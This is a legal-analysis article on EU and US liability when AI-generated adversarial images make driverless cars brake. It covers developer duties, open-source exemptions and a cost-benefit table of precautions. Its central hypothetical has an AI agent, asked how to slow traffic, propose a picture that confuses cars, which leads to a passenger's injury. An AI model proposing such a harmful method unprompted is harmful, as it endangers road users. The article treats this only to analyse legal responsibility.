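The AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These duties also apply to companies outside the EU that place a model on its market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The language model behind an agent framework would normally qualify as general-purpose, and the European Commission's guidelines also include large image generators. Developers have to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

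The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above a certain amount of training computation. They must test these models adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The adversarial testing looks for dangerous behaviour in the model itself, and systemic risks are those that can spread on a large scale. The EU's voluntary code of practice names four such risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. A false sign at a junction is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so even the largest developers have no clear duty to check whether their models help people make one.

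An agent framework without its own model falls between these categories. The company that offers it as a finished product may be the provider of an AI system, but the potential for misuse does not by itself make that system high-risk. The company's main duties would concern transparency. Developers of image generators already have to mark generated pictures in a machine-readable way, and the grace period for generators released before August 2026 ended on 2 December.

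Open-source developers have several exemptions.

| Rule | What open-source developers are spared | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI systems | Most duties | Rules on high-risk systems, prohibited practices and transparency |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model | Copyright policy and training-data summary; all duties if the model has systemic risk |
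| AI Act, components of high-risk systems | A written agreement to help the system's developer comply | General-purpose models are not exempt |
| Product Liability Directive | All liability, if they supply the software outside a commercial activity | Liability for software supplied for a price or, in most cases, for personal data |

These exemptions don't protect a company that builds free software into its own product. If a camera maker uses a public detector with a known weakness, the camera maker is liable for a resulting injury and the volunteers who wrote the detector are not. That seems right, because the company chose the detector and is paid for the camera.

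### Liability for foreseeable misuse

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned image generators that can foreseeably and reproducibly create intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the developer has taken reasonable safety measures. The developer has to expect that users will try to get round those measures. According to the preamble, the measures could include refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse, and what is reasonable may differ for an open-source release.

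A legislature could copy this rule for perception attacks, but developers would find it harder to follow because filters can't reliably recognise adversarial images. A developer told to prevent these images would have to block many harmless images or ignore the rule.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act as requiring developers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. The risk-management duty behind this reading applies only to high-risk systems, so it covers the face-recognition system under attack but not the generator that made the adversarial pattern.

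Supporters of wider liability can argue that the misuse is now foreseeable. Researchers showed in 2024 that a text prompt was enough to make a false stop sign. A company that earns money from a generator can include the cost of injuries in its price, and it knows more about its tool than any victim does. Without liability, it has little financial reason to study the problem, which may partly explain the lack of good filters.

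Opponents of liability reply that the same tools help manufacturers find weaknesses, and that the toolmaker usually can't tell a tester from an attacker. They add that nobody sues the maker of the printer used to produce an adversarial sign, though the printer contributed just as much. Liability might also do little to reduce attacks if people switched to free models whose developers are exempt or have no money to pay damages.

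American copyright law offers a compromise on liability for dual-use tools. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that customers could use to copy films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable because it had promoted its software for infringement. By analogy, the developer of a general attack library would not be liable for its users' crimes, but a company that advertised its tool as a way to make cars brake would be liable.

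This distinction works less well for agents, which can choose a harmful method that the user never asked for. Someone who asks a generator for a false stop sign supplies the dangerous idea himself, but an agent asked how to slow traffic might propose a picture that confuses cars. Holding the developer liable is much easier to justify when the agent proposes the method, because the developer can test how its agent answers ordinary requests without guessing anybody's motives.

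### One injury, several defendants

An earlier example shows how these rules combine. A man hung an agent's picture on his fence to slow the traffic, suspecting that it might confuse cars. Suppose the agent used a commercial image generator to draw the picture and checked it against a public detector. A driverless taxi, first sold in 2027, brakes hard, and a passenger hits her head. Her lost earnings and medical costs total €200,000.

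| Defendant | European Union | United States | Main difficulty for the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | Fault under national law | Negligence | Finding him, and getting paid |
| Toolmakers | Product liability, if the tool was defective | Negligence or design defect | Showing that the tool was at fault as well as the man |
| Carmaker | Product liability for the whole loss | Design defect or negligence, sometimes for a share only | Showing that the car was defective |
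| Taxi company | Often liable as the vehicle's keeper, without fault | Negligence | In the US, showing what it should have done |

The man is liable in both Europe and the United States, apart from any criminal charge. The passenger has to prove that he hung the picture, that he should have foreseen the danger and that the picture made the taxi brake. He can't avoid liability by blaming the software. Since January 2026, California law has explicitly barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. But he may not have €200,000, and liability insurance often excludes deliberate acts.

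The passenger's best argument against the toolmakers in Europe is that the agent was defective because it answered a harmless request with a dangerous plan and no warning. She would have a much weaker case if the man had asked for a way to make cars brake, because the preamble to the European Union's directive describes foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and deliberately endangering traffic isn't lawful. The image generator's developer is better protected than the agent's because it supplied only a picture, and the content of a picture file isn't a product. If volunteers published the framework for free, the directive doesn't apply to them.

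In the United States, a court might find that neither tool is legally a product, or that the man's decision to hang the picture was a superseding cause. American courts have also distinguished a product from the information in it. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by mushroom pickers who nearly died after relying on an encyclopedia. The judges suggested that software might be treated differently if it failed to do what it was designed to do. An agent that gives bad advice resembles the encyclopedia in that it supplies information, and faulty software in that it doesn't work as designed. A design defect claim would also require proof that a workable safeguard would have stopped this picture.

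The carmaker is the most promising defendant in Europe for a serious injury, because it can pay and can't deduct the man's share. The passenger still has to prove a defect, but the directive gives her several ways to do so. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the carmaker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The carmaker may try to rebut either presumption.

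A simple experiment could show what caused the braking. An expert would run the taxi's recorded footage through the same version of its software twice, once as recorded and once with the picture on the fence covered. If the software outputs a command to brake only in the first run, the picture was the cause. The expert needs the footage and the software, and the carmaker probably has both. American pre-trial discovery can force a company to hand them over, but the cost may not be worthwhile for a small injury.

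The passenger might not know about the picture. A taxi that brakes hard on an empty road appears to have malfunctioned, and the directive presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary circumstances. The carmaker would then have a reason to find the picture, so it could argue that the circumstances were not ordinary. Making that argument would also show the court that a picture on a fence can make its car brake.

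The taxi company's liability in Europe depends on national law. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries it causes in operation even without fault, and in France a driver or keeper can't use a third party's act as a defence against the victim. In both countries, the passenger may be able to claim from the company's insurer without proving anything about the detector, and the insurer can pursue the carmaker. The AI Act adds little to the company's duties, because its rules for deployers mostly don't apply to vehicles. If the company had built the taxi for its own use, it would count as the manufacturer under the directive.

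In the United States, the passenger would have to show that the taxi company was careless, although many states expect more care from companies that carry passengers. The company would be careless if it failed to install an update or ignored earlier incidents. For example, if six of its taxis had braked at the same fence that week, it would struggle to justify sending another one there.

### The wrongdoer or the cheapest protector

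These rules reflect two conflicting principles. One is that the person who did wrong should pay. Among these defendants, only the man knew about the picture and chose to hang it, so it seems unfair to make a carmaker and its customers pay for his decision. He also has less reason to behave if other people always pay. But this principle leaves the passenger uncompensated when the man can't pay or the police can't find him, and it gives the companies that could have prevented the injury no reason to do so.

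The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost, even if that person is not at fault. The invented figures below start from the five injuries in the earlier calculation, and each row assumes that nobody takes the other precautions.

| Hypothetical precaution | Cost | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
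| Taxi companies check for repeated braking at one spot | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| The agent's developer stops it from suggesting pictures that face a road | $50,000 | 0.25 | $200,000 |
| The carmaker changes the detector's software | $1,000,000 | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| The generator's developer screens every picture | $3,000,000 | 1 | $3,000,000 |

Calabresi's principle, applied strictly, would put the whole duty on the taxi companies and prevent only one of the five injuries. It makes more sense to require every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If an injury costs $1 million, this rule would require the first three precautions but not the fourth. Nobody has measured the real figures, and different ones could reverse the result. The generator's developer would move up the list if a filter could recognise dangerous pictures cheaply, or if attackers switched from road signs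 to targets that the carmaker's update doesn't protect.
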